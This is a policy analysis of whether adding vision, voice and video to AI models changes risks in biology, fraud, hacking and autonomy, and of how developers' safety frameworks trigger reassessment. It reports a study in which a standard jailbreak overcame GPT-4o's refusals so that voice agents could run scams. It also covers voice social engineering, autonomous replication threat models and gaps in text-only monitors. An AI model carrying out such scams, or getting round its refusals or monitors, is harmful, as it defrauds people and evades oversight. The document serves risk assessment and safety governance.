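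Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* that untrained people often lack skill rather than knowledge. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, expects that non-experts may struggle to interpret written instructions in the laboratory, and that a model which can interpret images could help them find their mistakes.

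Sending a model pictures can add to uplift only if the beginner sends a useful picture, the model interprets it correctly, and the beginner understands the answer and acts on it. The beginner must also do better than they would with the model's written answers, a search engine and instructional videos. Researchers have often tested how well models interpret laboratory pictures, but have rarely tested whether this kind of help makes beginners more successful than text does.

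### GPT-4o's biology assessment

Before rating GPT-4o Low in biology, OpenAI worked with Gryphon Scientific, a firm with expertise in dangerous pathogens, to design the questions for its study with experts and novices. OpenAI also gave the model an automated test of tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (working out why an experiment has failed). The model scored 69%, counting its most common answer from ten attempts at each question. That result is hard to judge without a human score on the same questions.

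It is unclear whether either test used pictures. In a footnote on the first page of the system card, OpenAI wrote that most of its tests for severe risks focused on GPT-4o's "text and vision capabilities", depending on the risk. Later in the card, it described the same tests as covering text, plus audio for persuasion. Its description of the biology tests does not mention pictures. The two general statements could both be true if OpenAI used pictures for some risks but not for biology.

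The answer matters less than it might seem for the study with people, because participants did no laboratory work and so had no failed experiments to photograph.

Scientists among OpenAI's outside testers found that GPT-4o could sometimes interpret pictures of contaminated bacterial cultures and could identify some protein families from pictures of a protein's structure. It often misread text in pictures, especially scientific terms and genetic sequences. OpenAI reported these findings in a discussion of how AI might speed up science, not in its assessment of biological weapons, and gave examples instead of scores.

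The Low rating was probably still right. The UK AI Security Institute found that until about the middle of 2025, a year after GPT-4o came out, models' answers to picture-based laboratory questions were far worse than the advice of a PhD student in a relevant laboratory.

### Tests with laboratory pictures

The best-known test of this kind is the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety published with other researchers in April 2025. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN 52 An Expert Virology Benchmark*, virologists with PhD-level training wrote and checked the test's 322 questions, and designed them to be hard to answer with a web search. eWeek reported that the pictures show real laboratory situations. The test focuses on methods that could be used for both medicine and weapons, and leaves out openly hazardous material.

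Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though they could use the internet and answered only questions in their own specialties. Their score was low partly because they had to pick every correct statement from a list. OpenAI's o3, the best model at the time, scored 43.8% and beat 94% of the experts on the questions each expert had answered. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills*, a summary of the results, points out that AI models had overtaken experts many months before anyone could confirm it, and the public was using those models in the meantime.

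Scores have risen since then. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 before its release and measured 52.0% on the full test, more than any expert who had taken it. The only earlier model to outscore every expert was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. SecureBio later measured about 54% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Many other biology tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish leading models, but Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* named this one as an exception.

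These results show that models can answer difficult questions that come with pictures, but not how much the pictures help, because a question's text may contain most of what a model needs. Measuring the pictures' contribution would require asking the same questions with and without them. Researchers have instead compared the full test with the questions that never had pictures. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report (2026)* used this text-only subset of 101 questions.

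*Reasoning4Sciences (2026)*, a survey of AI models for science, cites an evaluation which found that text-only subsets already show the key trends. This can help a developer tell whether its new model is better at virology than its last one. But the trends could be the same even if seeing the images raised every model's score by ten points, so the finding cannot replace a direct comparison of scores with and without images.

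A second version of the test came out in July 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report (2026)*, experts scored 21.1% on the 107 text-only questions in this version. This is close to their 22.1% on the whole first version, so questions without pictures do not seem to be much easier for people. The report cautions that Beam's results on these questions do not apply to the full test with pictures.

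OpenAI has used a similar set of 350 unpublished questions from SecureBio. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card (2025)* reports that all the models tested scored above the human average of 40%, including the two gpt-oss models, which accept only text. A high score on this test, which OpenAI describes as multimodal, therefore does not by itself show that a model can interpret laboratory pictures.

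Two other tests give a better idea of how well models can do this. The UK AI Security Institute based its questions on problems a beginner would have when following laboratory instructions, such as reading the display on a piece of equipment, and worded them as a beginner would. Experts scored 42%, 48% and 64% on the three tasks. Models beat the experts for the first time in mid-2025.

The institute's models had overtaken experts on written troubleshooting questions a year earlier, in mid-2024. The two sets of questions differ in other ways, so the pictures may not explain the whole gap. But the gap suggests that in 2024, a developer that tested a model's troubleshooting only with text would have overestimated how well it could advise someone from a photograph, and so would have erred on the side of caution in assessing this ability.

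*VIALS (2026)*, a test of how well models interpret images from the life sciences, suggests that they are still unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash shared the top score of 26.5% in August 2026, and no model got more than 17% of the questions right three times in a row. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on evolutionary trees, at 43.5%, but reading these would not help someone much at a laboratory bench. The same model scored about 54% on the Virology Capabilities Test. The tests cover different material, but the difference is a reason not to treat a high score on one picture-based test as evidence that a model can interpret whatever a beginner photographs.

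### The Los Alamos study

In 2024, OpenAI and Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, announced a study that would have tested live guidance directly. OpenAI said it would evaluate how models like GPT-4o can help people with tasks in a physical laboratory "through multimodal capabilities like vision and voice". Earlier studies had given people written tasks and text-only models, and Los Alamos expected this to be the first experiment with multimodal models in a laboratory. It planned to measure how much ChatGPT improved experts' accuracy and how many tasks they completed.

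The researchers did publish results, but from a different study. Los Alamos National Laboratory's short official account, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (July 2025), does not mention voice or video. Romero-Severson and colleagues published the full paper that December. Their participants were ten laboratory employees with no experience of this kind of work, rather than experts, and the AI group typed its questions to o1, a reasoning model.

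The researchers started with a version of ChatGPT that could take in and produce video, audio and text, because they thought untrained people might respond better to spoken and visual instructions. The volunteers mostly found it distracting and went back to the written instructions. Some complained that the AI interrupted with too many questions, others disliked its voice, and some had trouble pointing the camera at their work. The model also repeatedly told people to press a red button that their equipment did not have.

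This is the only published evidence on live guidance from the original plan. It suggests that voice and video made the model less useful, but the evidence is weak. The researchers did not report how many people tried this version or how well they did, and they noted that its interface was less polished than those of public products. They also changed the model and the modality at once. The imaginary buttons seemed to go away with o1, perhaps because it reasoned better or because it could look things up in its "deep research" mode. A better model with a camera might also have avoided the mistake.

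Romero-Severson and colleagues expect voice and video to be essential to the kind of AI laboratory assistant that would help unskilled people most. Some of the volunteers' complaints may no longer apply to newer voice models such as GPT-Live.

In the final study, both groups had three days to make harmless bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. Three of the five people with o1 completed the work on their first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet. If the AI had made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would occur in about one in four such studies. After a second attempt, four people with o1 and three without had finished. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for three people with o1 and two without.

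Specialists also helped participants who got stuck, which probably narrowed the gap. The researchers presented the study as a pilot and recommended closely observing how people use AI rather than testing for statistical significance. The main result does not show whether modality matters, because neither group had voice or video.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A much larger trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested models that could interpret photographs. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks with safe materials. Three of the tasks represent the main steps of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Half the participants could use the internet but not AI, and the other half could use both the internet and the leading mid-2025 models from OpenAI, Google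 DeepMind and Anthropic, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the scientists who judged the results did not know which group each sample came from.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the non-profit organisation that ran the trial, gives the share of each group that succeeded:

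| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 78% | 82% |
| Growing human cells (core task) | 55% | 69% |
| Assembling DNA (core task) | 18% | 16% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core task) | 12% | 18% |
| Measuring RNA | 7% | 10% |
| All three core tasks | 7% | 5% |

None of these differences was statistically significant. Only nine people completed all three core tasks, five of them without AI. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. People with AI also got further through the intermediate steps. The trial is good evidence against a very large effect, but it could easily have missed a moderate one. The researchers calculated that if AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, they would have had a 36% chance of detecting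 the effect.

Participants could send photographs to the models and had been taught before the trial how to use the vision features. About 60% uploaded at least one image. The true share may be higher, because the researchers could count uploads only to OpenAI's and Google's models. They did not report voice use.

People who uploaded more images were not more likely to succeed at growing cells, the task for which the researchers ran this analysis (odds ratio 0.95, range 0.59 to 1.52). This is the closest the trial comes to measuring the effect of photographs, but it is weak evidence against their usefulness because participants chose when to send them. People whose cells are dying have more reason to ask for help than people whose cells are thriving, so photographs could have helped those who were doing badly and still show no link with success. The range is also wide enough to include a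 useful benefit or a real harm.

The trial gives some evidence that written instructions are not enough. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations may be better than text-based interaction for teaching skills such as keeping samples sterile or judging cell health by eye.

However, YouTube's popularity also makes it harder for a new modality to add uplift. Anyone with an internet connection can already watch an expert at work, and more than half of the people without AI grew the cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because it relies on tacit knowledge. A model that generates diagrams or describes a technique aloud would have to be more useful than those videos. Its main advantage over them would be that it can respond to the beginner's own results.

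When assembling DNA, by contrast, participants with AI struggled because the models often gave them incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials. A camera would not have corrected those errors. Where the main obstacle is the model's knowledge or reasoning, a better text model is likely to add more uplift than a new modality.

The UK AI Security Institute has reported more positive results for AI in its own laboratory studies. Beginners with access to a model could succeed at difficult tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues found no such link between use and success at growing cells. The institute's report gives no figures for its laboratory studies, and the link could also arise because more determined people both use the model more and try harder. In a written task, the institute found that non-experts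 with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for a virology experiment, compared with people who had only the internet. The difference between this result and the laboratory trial shows how much can go wrong when people try to carry out good instructions, and photographs and live guidance would have to help at that stage.

The trial is also an outdated guide to what current models can do. Participants mainly used models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5, and had GPT-5 only for roughly the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate. Active Site wants to repeat the trial as models, multimodal interfaces and people's skill at using AI improve.

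### Laboratory work since the trial

No later trial appears to have repeated this comparison with newer models, or to have tested photographs or voice separately. OpenAI has tested GPT-5 in a laboratory with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity company. According to Axios' *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025), the model suggested improvements to laboratory procedures, scientists carried them out and reported the results, and the model then made new suggestions. This shows that a model can contribute to laboratory research when skilled people do the work, but not whether live guidance can give a beginner those skills.

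Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, a system that a team from Stanford and Princeton developed specifically for live guidance. A camera in the goggles watches the wearer's hands, and a display shows the next step and flashes a warning if the person reaches for the wrong tube. This could overcome two of the problems at Los Alamos, since the wearer does not have to position a camera or listen to a voice. It also offers much more than sending a chatbot an occasional photograph, because it can detect mistakes that the beginner is unaware of making.

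LabOS makes it more plausible that live guidance will eventually help beginners. It is less useful for assessing the release of a voice or image feature in a general chatbot, because it combines a camera, a display and software designed for laboratory work. If people do better with the goggles, any of these could be the reason.

### How to measure what the modality adds

Researchers have measured how well models answer questions about laboratory pictures and how much beginners gain from having AI, but not whether beginners gain more when the same model can also see or speak, so any extra gain is still an assumption. The bioweapons expert who reviewed pictures from ChatGPT Images 2.0 did not test this either, because no one tried to use the pictures as part of the review.

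A trial could test whether images and live guidance add to biological uplift by giving all participants the same model and internet access, but allowing only half of them to send photographs or talk to the model. Both groups should work on tasks where the obstacle is practical skill, because a photograph is unlikely to help someone who has the wrong genetic sequence.

Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose 69% of the people limited to text grew the cells, as in the AI group of the 2026 trial. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 79%, researchers would need about 300 people in each group, four times as many as in that trial. About 60 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 89%, but such a large effect from photographs alone would be surprising.

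A study much cheaper than a laboratory trial could answer part of the question. Researchers could ask beginners to describe a failed experiment in writing and photograph it, then give the model either the description or the photograph and have experts judge its advice. If the advice was equally good, photographs would probably add little for that model, at least for problems the beginner had noticed. If the advice was much better with the photograph, a laboratory trial would be more worthwhile. This would test the original argument for image input, that beginners may not know which details to describe.

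Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend a similar compromise for live guidance. They do not think developers can run a laboratory study for every new release, so they propose running a few large studies to find out exactly where AI helps people, then recreating those moments in video, audio and text to test each new model. They also warn that even a change to the user interface could increase or reduce uplift. If they are right, a model's earlier laboratory results may no longer apply after a developer adds a camera or a voice, even if the model's knowledge of biology has not changed.

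## Whether new modalities change cyberattack, fraud and autonomy risks

Someone making a biological weapon has to do the physical work, so a model can mostly just give advice. But hacking and fraud happen largely on computers and telephones, so a model might carry them out itself, and new modalities could help it. A model that can see a screen can operate software designed for people. One that talks can deceive someone by telephone, and one that produces realistic voices or faces can impersonate a person the victim trusts.

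### Seeing a screen and using software

Some AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf) use screenshots to decide where to click and what to type. OpenAI's Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser this way. Such an agent needs both image input and tools that control the mouse and keyboard, so if it can do something dangerous, either could be the reason.

OpenAI has mostly treated tools as the source of the risk. When it added image input to GPT-4 in 2023, it judged that images did not meaningfully change the risk of self-replication. In July 2026, it called the cybersecurity risk from GPT-Live's voice models "highly constrained" because they had little access to tools and could not run code. Two months later, OpenAI wrote that Astra, the first model it rated Critical in cybersecurity, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with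 the right tools and access".

OpenAI takes a similar approach to biology. Its framework includes an example assessment that tests how useful the model's information is and how well the model can use relevant tools, for example to order materials online. It cites earlier system cards, including Operator's, for more detail on such tests. An agent that can use a browser may therefore affect the risk of biological weapons as well as hacking, because it could buy some of the materials.

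Agents can often use software without seeing the screen. In *Voice-Enabled AI Agents can Perform Common Scams*, Fang, Bowman and Kang (2024) built agents that operated real websites, including a bank's, by reading each page's code. Most hacking also works through typed commands, as in the contests OpenAI used to test GPT-4o.

Image input probably matters more when an agent can't read what is on the screen as text, as with some older software or a computer it controls remotely. CAPTCHAs are the clearest case, because an agent that cannot solve one may be unable to open the accounts it needs to rent a server or receive money. Image input may therefore sometimes affect autonomy, even if tools usually matter more.

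A developer could separate the effect of image input from the effect of tools by giving one agent the same tasks with page code only, with screenshots only and with both. If screenshots barely improved the agent's performance, the developer could rely on its earlier tests when it added image input and run new ones only when it added tools.

Hacking by an AI agent can be severe enough for safety frameworks to cover, whether or not the agent needs image input. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in cybersecurity if it can automate entire cyber operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting important vulnerabilities.

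Autonomy is less straightforward because OpenAI split that category in 2025. It continued to track self-improvement, but moved long-range autonomy and autonomous replication and adaptation to its research categories. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. Autonomous replication and adaptation includes a model's ability to survive, copy itself and acquire resources. If seeing a screen made a model better at working alone for long periods, this would affect its rating in a tracked category only if it also made the model more dangerous in biology, hacking or AI research.

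### Voice agents that make scam calls

Fang and colleagues gave GPT-4o's voice model a browser and instructions for five common kinds of scam. GPT-4o sometimes refused to handle people's login details, but a standard jailbreak prompt overcame this. One of the researchers played a credulous victim. These voice agents succeeded in 36% of calls. The researchers checked the outcome on the real websites, for example by confirming that money had moved.

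The success rate ranged from 20% to 60% depending on the scam, but the agents made only five attempts at each, so one more success would have raised a rate by 20 percentage points. Successful calls took up to about three minutes and cost less than $0.75 on average. That figure excludes failed calls, and if those cost as much as successful ones, each success would have cost about $1.80, which is still very cheap.

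The experiment tested whether an agent could do the practical work of a scam while talking to a victim who was already willing to cooperate. A real caller would have to overcome suspicion first. The experiment did not test that kind of persuasion, so the 36% is not an estimate of how many people would fall for such a call.

For many of the scams, most failures came from the model mishearing something, such as a password. Better speech recognition alone could therefore have made these agents more successful, and a developer that tested the same model only in text would have missed this. Fang and colleagues regarded their results as a lower bound for future agents, and models have improved greatly since 2024.

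*ScamAgents* (2025) studied the conversation itself, testing three models on simulated scam calls with 100 runs each. It counted a run as a full success if the model established credibility, gained trust, obtained sensitive information and stayed consistent without refusing. Meta's Llama 3 70B did best, with full success in 74% of runs. But the victims were simulated, and may be much easier to deceive than real people.

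Figueiredo and colleagues provide stronger evidence with ViKing, an automated caller they built from a language model, speech synthesis and a telephone connection. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), a study of how people perceive synthetic voices in scam calls, reports that such callers obtained sensitive information "at substantial rates" in controlled experiments.

Building trust over a longer period does not seem to be a major obstacle either. In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), participants spent seven days in contact with an AI partner and a human one, both following the same instructions from a romance scam, and trusted the AI more. After the experiment, the researchers revealed that one partner was an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants could then tell which. The study compared an AI with a person, so it does not show how much a voice adds.

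Criminals can add voice to a text model themselves. Llama 3 70B works only in text, and ViKing combined a language model with separate speech software. A native voice model still responds faster, and the long pauses of ChatGPT's original pipeline would make many people suspicious on the telephone. Adding native voice therefore makes an existing kind of scam more convincing, but it increases risk less than it would if text models could not be used on the telephone at all.

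### Losses from impersonation

In 2026, fraudsters posed as a chief executive on WhatsApp, cloned a lawyer's voice and got Fideuram, a bank in Italy's Intesa Sanpaolo group, to transfer $108 million. About €36 million was still missing in late September, according to IBTimes UK's *Scammers Posed as a Bank CEO and Cloned a Lawyer's Voice* (2026). Fideuram's chairman believed the request and told the finance department to arrange the payments, according to Reuters' *AI Messaging Scam Costs Italy's Top Bank Intesa Millions, Sources Say* (2026). The fraud also relied on written messages, so it is unclear how much of the loss the voice cloning caused.

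US prosecutors announced a larger case in November, accusing three people of using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million. CBS News' *3 allegedly used AI to steal some $129 million from companies* reports that the alleged scheme targeted thousands of companies over more than a year and a half, and that victims included hospital systems and a bank. The three were in custody in Europe awaiting extradition, according to ABC News' *Trio used AI to impersonate corporate execs* (2026), and no court has yet ruled on the accusations.

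Fraudsters also target families. Greek police broke up a group that cloned the voices of victims' relatives and took an estimated €1 million or more, according to Enikos' *To ελληνικό FBI «ξεσκέπασε» AI απάτη-«μαμούθ»* (2026). Fang and colleagues cite a similar fraud using video, in which a finance worker paid out $25 million after a call with a fake chief financial officer.

The best official figures come from the FBI, which collects complaints about internet crime in the United States. It reported AI-related losses separately for the first time in April 2026, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) gives these figures for 2025:

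| Type of crime | AI-related complaints | AI-related losses | Share of all losses from this crime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment scams | 4,356 | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| Romance and other confidence scams | 626 | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Employment scams | 691 | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
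| All internet crime | 22,364 | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, a criminal typically poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money. The average loss in AI-related complaints of this crime was about $224,000, compared with $123,000 across all complaints of it. AI may make these frauds more effective, but companies may also investigate large losses more thoroughly and so discover AI's involvement more often.

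These figures do not show how much voice, images or video added. Investment scammers use AI both to write thousands of different conversations and to make videos of celebrities, and the FBI does not separate the two. The clearest figure for voice cloning is the just over $5 million that victims reported losing to "distress" scams, in which a caller imitates a relative in trouble.

The true losses are probably higher, because many people do not report fraud and some never learn that a voice was fake. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million in AI-related investment losses and more than $8 billion in total investment losses shows that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved, but the gap would also exist if most of these scams did not use AI. The Fideuram case is better evidence that annual totals can mislead, because that one fraud involved more than three times the AI-related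 business email losses the FBI recorded for all of 2025.

### Whether many small harms should count as severe

Almost all of this fraud falls far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's definition of severe harm. The FBI's $893 million would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach $200 billion. Even the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to all internet crime in 2025 is about a tenth of that. If a new voice feature doubled or tripled AI fraud, the losses would still be far below the threshold.

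One could object that small losses add up, since OpenAI's definition gives no period over which to count the damage. Fang and colleagues cite an official estimate that phone scams cost Americans as much as $40 billion a year. If voice agents doubled that cost, the extra damage could reach $40 billion in one year and $200 billion in five.

OpenAI also adds up smaller harms in other parts of its framework. It tracks cybersecurity partly because a model could greatly increase the volume of existing attacks, and its description of autonomous replication includes illegal activities that "collectively" cause severe harm. It is not obvious why thousands of automated scam calls should be treated differently from thousands of automated break-ins.

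The framework also requires that the harm be immediate or impossible to remedy. Losses from fraud build up gradually, which gives banks and telephone companies time to respond, for example by requiring further checks on large payments. An attack on a power grid might leave no time to respond. Fraud by voice agents could still meet some of the other criteria. Researchers can measure it, and it might count as new because OpenAI's definition includes outcomes that people could not previously achieve at the same scale or cost.

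OpenAI replies that its other safeguards deal with lesser harms, and that a high threshold ensures the worst risks get enough attention. It has had such safeguards for voice since 2024, when it built a classifier to stop GPT-4o from imitating people. It also had testers try to use GPT-Live for scams and impersonation. These measures address fraud more directly than a test designed for weapons would.

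But they do not come with the framework's commitments. OpenAI has promised not to release a model with High capability in a tracked category until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and to publish its reasoning for major releases. The framework sets no level of fraud capability that would delay a release. Its definition of severity also leaves out harms that involve no deaths, grave injuries or large financial losses, such as the sexual images people have made with Grok, xAI's chatbot.

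A developer can reasonably leave fraud to other policies if it tests for fraud whenever it adds a voice and publishes the results. OpenAI has done only part of this for GPT-Live, because it published no scores for scams. Its policy may also change with the framework rewrite that Constantin reported.

### Speech as part of a cyberattack

Attackers often get into a computer system through social engineering, which means deceiving people, for example by calling a help desk and asking for a new password. A model's ability to speak is therefore relevant to OpenAI's framework, because the framework's definition of long-range autonomy covers a model that could carry out something like a major cyberattack without human direction, "including successful social engineering attacks when needed".

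A model that is good at hacking might fail against a company whose software has no flaws it can exploit. If it could also talk convincingly, it might get a password by telephone and carry out the rest of the attack itself. A text-only hacking test would miss this ability, and so would a persuasion test that measures political opinions. A developer would have to test the model's speech and hacking together to detect it, with the target organisation's consent.

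Attackers can do some of this with text, since many of these attacks begin with an email. A voice matters most when the target expects to speak to someone. The FBI describes job applicants who appear to use fake voices in online interviews, generally to gain access to a company's private network. Victims' reported financial losses are therefore a poor measure of how dangerous this tactic is.

Long-range autonomy is a research category, so OpenAI does not have to test it before each release. Instead, any model that is High or Critical in a tracked category needs a report on the safeguards that would stop the model itself from causing severe harm. OpenAI already treats GPT-5.6 and Astra as High or above, so adding voice to either would not by itself create a new obligation. Adding voice should still affect what the report covers, because restricting which computers an agent can reach does not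 stop it from persuading a person to act for it.

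## What developers' safety frameworks say about new modalities

The triggers in a developer's safety framework partly determine whether the developer investigates any of these risks after adding a modality. A trigger can be a large increase in the computing power used for training, a sign that a model has become more capable, a scheduled date or the release of a new model. Adding a modality may not set off any of them. For example, switching on a camera feature may take little extra training, leave a model's scores on written tests unchanged, fall between two scheduled reviews and happen months after the model's release.

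At least twelve developers have published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, also lists Meta, xAI, Amazon and Microsoft. The comparison is partly out of date because it covers version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy and version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's, and both companies issued new versions in 2026.

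### OpenAI's first framework and the March 2025 decision

When OpenAI launched GPT-4o's image generator in March 2025, its December 2023 framework was still in force. OpenAI had given two examples of when to test again: a major algorithmic breakthrough, or a more than twofold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for improvements in training methods). Adding image output probably involved neither change.

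But the rule covered any non-trivial change in capability, and a change in one category was enough, because OpenAI's commitments applied "when any of the tracked risk categories increase in severity". An increase was hardest to rule out for persuasion.

OpenAI also accepted in its 2023 framework that a new way of using a model could change the model's risk assessment. The framework describes a hypothetical case in which staff discover a much better prompting technique. They then forecast that a model still in training will be more dangerous than they had expected, and OpenAI's safety advisers urgently review the forecast. A new output modality could likewise bring out abilities that earlier tests missed.

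The framework therefore allowed OpenAI to skip the tests if it judged the change trivial, but that does not show the judgement was right. New tests might not have stopped the launch. OpenAI could release any model that it rated Medium or lower with safeguards in place, so pictures would have blocked the launch only if they had raised GPT-4o's persuasion rating to High.

Under OpenAI's 2023 framework, the testing team could have recorded such a judgement in the monthly report it had to send to the Safety Advisory Group, the company's leadership and the board. The public would not have seen these reports, and OpenAI left the monthly schedule out of the framework's next version.

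### "Significant new features" in the second framework

Three weeks after the image launch, OpenAI published the second version of its framework, which relies on two internal documents. The Capabilities Report collects the results of tests for dangerous capabilities, and the Safeguards Report lists the ways a product could lead to severe harm and the protections against each.

The framework covers a new or updated product if it could plausibly reach a capability threshold and no existing Safeguards Report addresses the resulting risks. OpenAI gives four examples:

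- a frontier model that it plans to release
- an agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do
- a significant change in how people can use an existing model, such as "significant new features", if it makes either report "no longer reasonably applicable"
- a minor update or distilled model (one trained to imitate another) that turns out to be much more capable than expected

Modality is not on the list, but live video or image output would fit the third example. OpenAI may not know whether an old Capabilities Report applies to a model that now accepts images until it has tested the model with them. So it has to rely on weaker evidence, such as the model's general ability or results from similar products, to decide whether to test.

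The clause is more demanding for models already rated High, because it also applies when the Safeguards Report is out of date. Adding a camera may not make such a model more dangerous, but a text filter cannot check the camera's images. The framework could therefore apply to a new feature simply because existing safeguards work poorly on it.

According to a footnote on derived models, however, if OpenAI has found that a model is below High, versions that it fine-tunes or distils from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to think they are significantly more capable. OpenAI could add video by fine-tuning a text model, so the same feature could fall under either the clause on new features or the footnote, depending on how the engineers built it.

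Once OpenAI's framework applies, its tests should use the product's most capable settings and approximate everything a determined attacker could get from it. This implies testing with the camera on if the camera would help an attacker. But OpenAI does not say that the tests must use the new modality, so automated text tests might satisfy the rule.

### The 2026 governance document

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026. It said its older framework "remains the foundation" of its approach. The new framework describes three occasions when OpenAI may look again at a model it has already assessed.

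Models that come under the EU's AI Act have a Model Report, which sets out their risks and safeguards. OpenAI will reassess such a model and update its report if it has reasonable grounds to believe its basis for accepting the risks no longer holds. Examples include further training that materially changes the model's capabilities, and a change in the model's "use or integrations into OpenAI's systems" that materially increases risk. The second example is the closest OpenAI comes to mentioning modalities, since building a text model into a video product would be such an integration.

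OpenAI also decides every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities have not materially changed, if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI "may from time to time" also run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model.

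The document sets the bar for severe harm at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, which is much lower than in the older framework. This may not bring more of the harms from voice and images into scope, because OpenAI describes the middle tiers for biology and cyberattack in almost the same words as the older "High" thresholds. A model therefore has to be about as capable as before to reach them.

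A more useful addition requires OpenAI to record the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks might no longer apply. OpenAI could list a new modality as one of these conditions, just as it named new tools as a reason to reassess GPT-Live's safeguards.

### A worked example: adding live video

Suppose OpenAI rates a text model High in biology and well below High in cybersecurity and self-improvement, and now wants to let users share live video from their phones.

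When it is unclear whether OpenAI's framework covers a feature, the Safety Advisory Group makes the final decision, but OpenAI does not specify who must bring such cases to the group. If the people launching the feature think it is clearly exempt, the group may never discuss it. An employee who disagrees can report a possible violation through the company's policy for raising concerns.

The group would then consider each category. Video is unlikely to take the model over the thresholds for cybersecurity or self-improvement, because the model is far below both. In biology, the next threshold is Critical, which a model reaches if it can help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without human intervention. Letting the model watch a beginner work through a camera would be unlikely to give it either ability.

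The remaining question is whether the safeguards cover video. A user might point the camera at a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. If the existing Safeguards Report relies on monitors that process only text, it does not address this kind of request, and the framework should apply. OpenAI would have to show that its refusals and monitors work on video, but might not need new dangerous-capability tests.

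The outcome would be different for a model just below High in biology. The group would have to decide whether live guidance could plausibly take it over the threshold. No trial has measured how much video adds to uplift, and the volunteers at Los Alamos found an early version distracting. But "plausible" is a low standard, so weak evidence is a reason to test. For a model far below High in every category, OpenAI could reasonably rely on its earlier results.

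If the group decided that the feature was covered, OpenAI would run its usual tests and the group would make a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership, meaning the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses, makes the final decision. The leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without consulting them. The board can reverse the leadership's decision.

What OpenAI would publish depends on how it classifies the launch. For "major deployments", a term it does not define, OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the results in each category and its reasons for releasing the product, though it may shorten or redact them. In its April 2025 announcement, OpenAI promised to publish findings "with each frontier model release", but a camera feature for an existing model is not obviously such a release.

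If OpenAI decided that the framework did not cover live video, it would not have to publish anything under the framework. Outsiders then could not tell whether the group had considered the feature and found it safe or had never discussed it.

The governance document might give OpenAI a second chance to assess the added risk. If the text model came under the EU's rules, OpenAI would have to update its Model Report when adding video materially increased the risk. Otherwise, OpenAI might review the feature at the next six-monthly check, but people could have been using it for almost half a year by then. Even then, OpenAI could skip the update if it considered the model's capabilities unchanged.

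### Google DeepMind names modality

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) explicitly mentions modality. Google fully assesses a new frontier model before its first external release. It repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has meaningful new capabilities or performs materially better, and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the model's risks.

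To decide whether a model has changed enough to need a new risk assessment, Google examines versions that have finished a round of post-training. It considers characteristics such as their origin, size, modality and general benchmark scores. It may also run shortened versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that a model is still below the thresholds.

Listing modality makes Google less likely to overlook a new one, but it does not require Google to run any test. The timing of checks may also leave a gap. Training a text model to understand live video would prompt a check when the training ended, but if Google switched on an ability the model already had, there might be no new training to prompt one.

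Google also sets "alert thresholds" below its critical levels, to warn that a model might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. This is a cautious version of the earlier condition *T* + *D* < *H*. If a model's text results are below the alert threshold, and the margin between that threshold and the critical level is larger than anything video could plausibly add, Google can safely skip a new test. But Google does not give the size of these margins in the framework.

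Google's framework mentions modality, but its threshold for harmful manipulation does not cover some of the effects of new modalities. The threshold applies to a model that can substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour "over the course of interactions with the model". A persuasive voice assistant could meet this definition, but the ability to make fake photographs probably would not count, because most of the people deceived by them would never have used the model.

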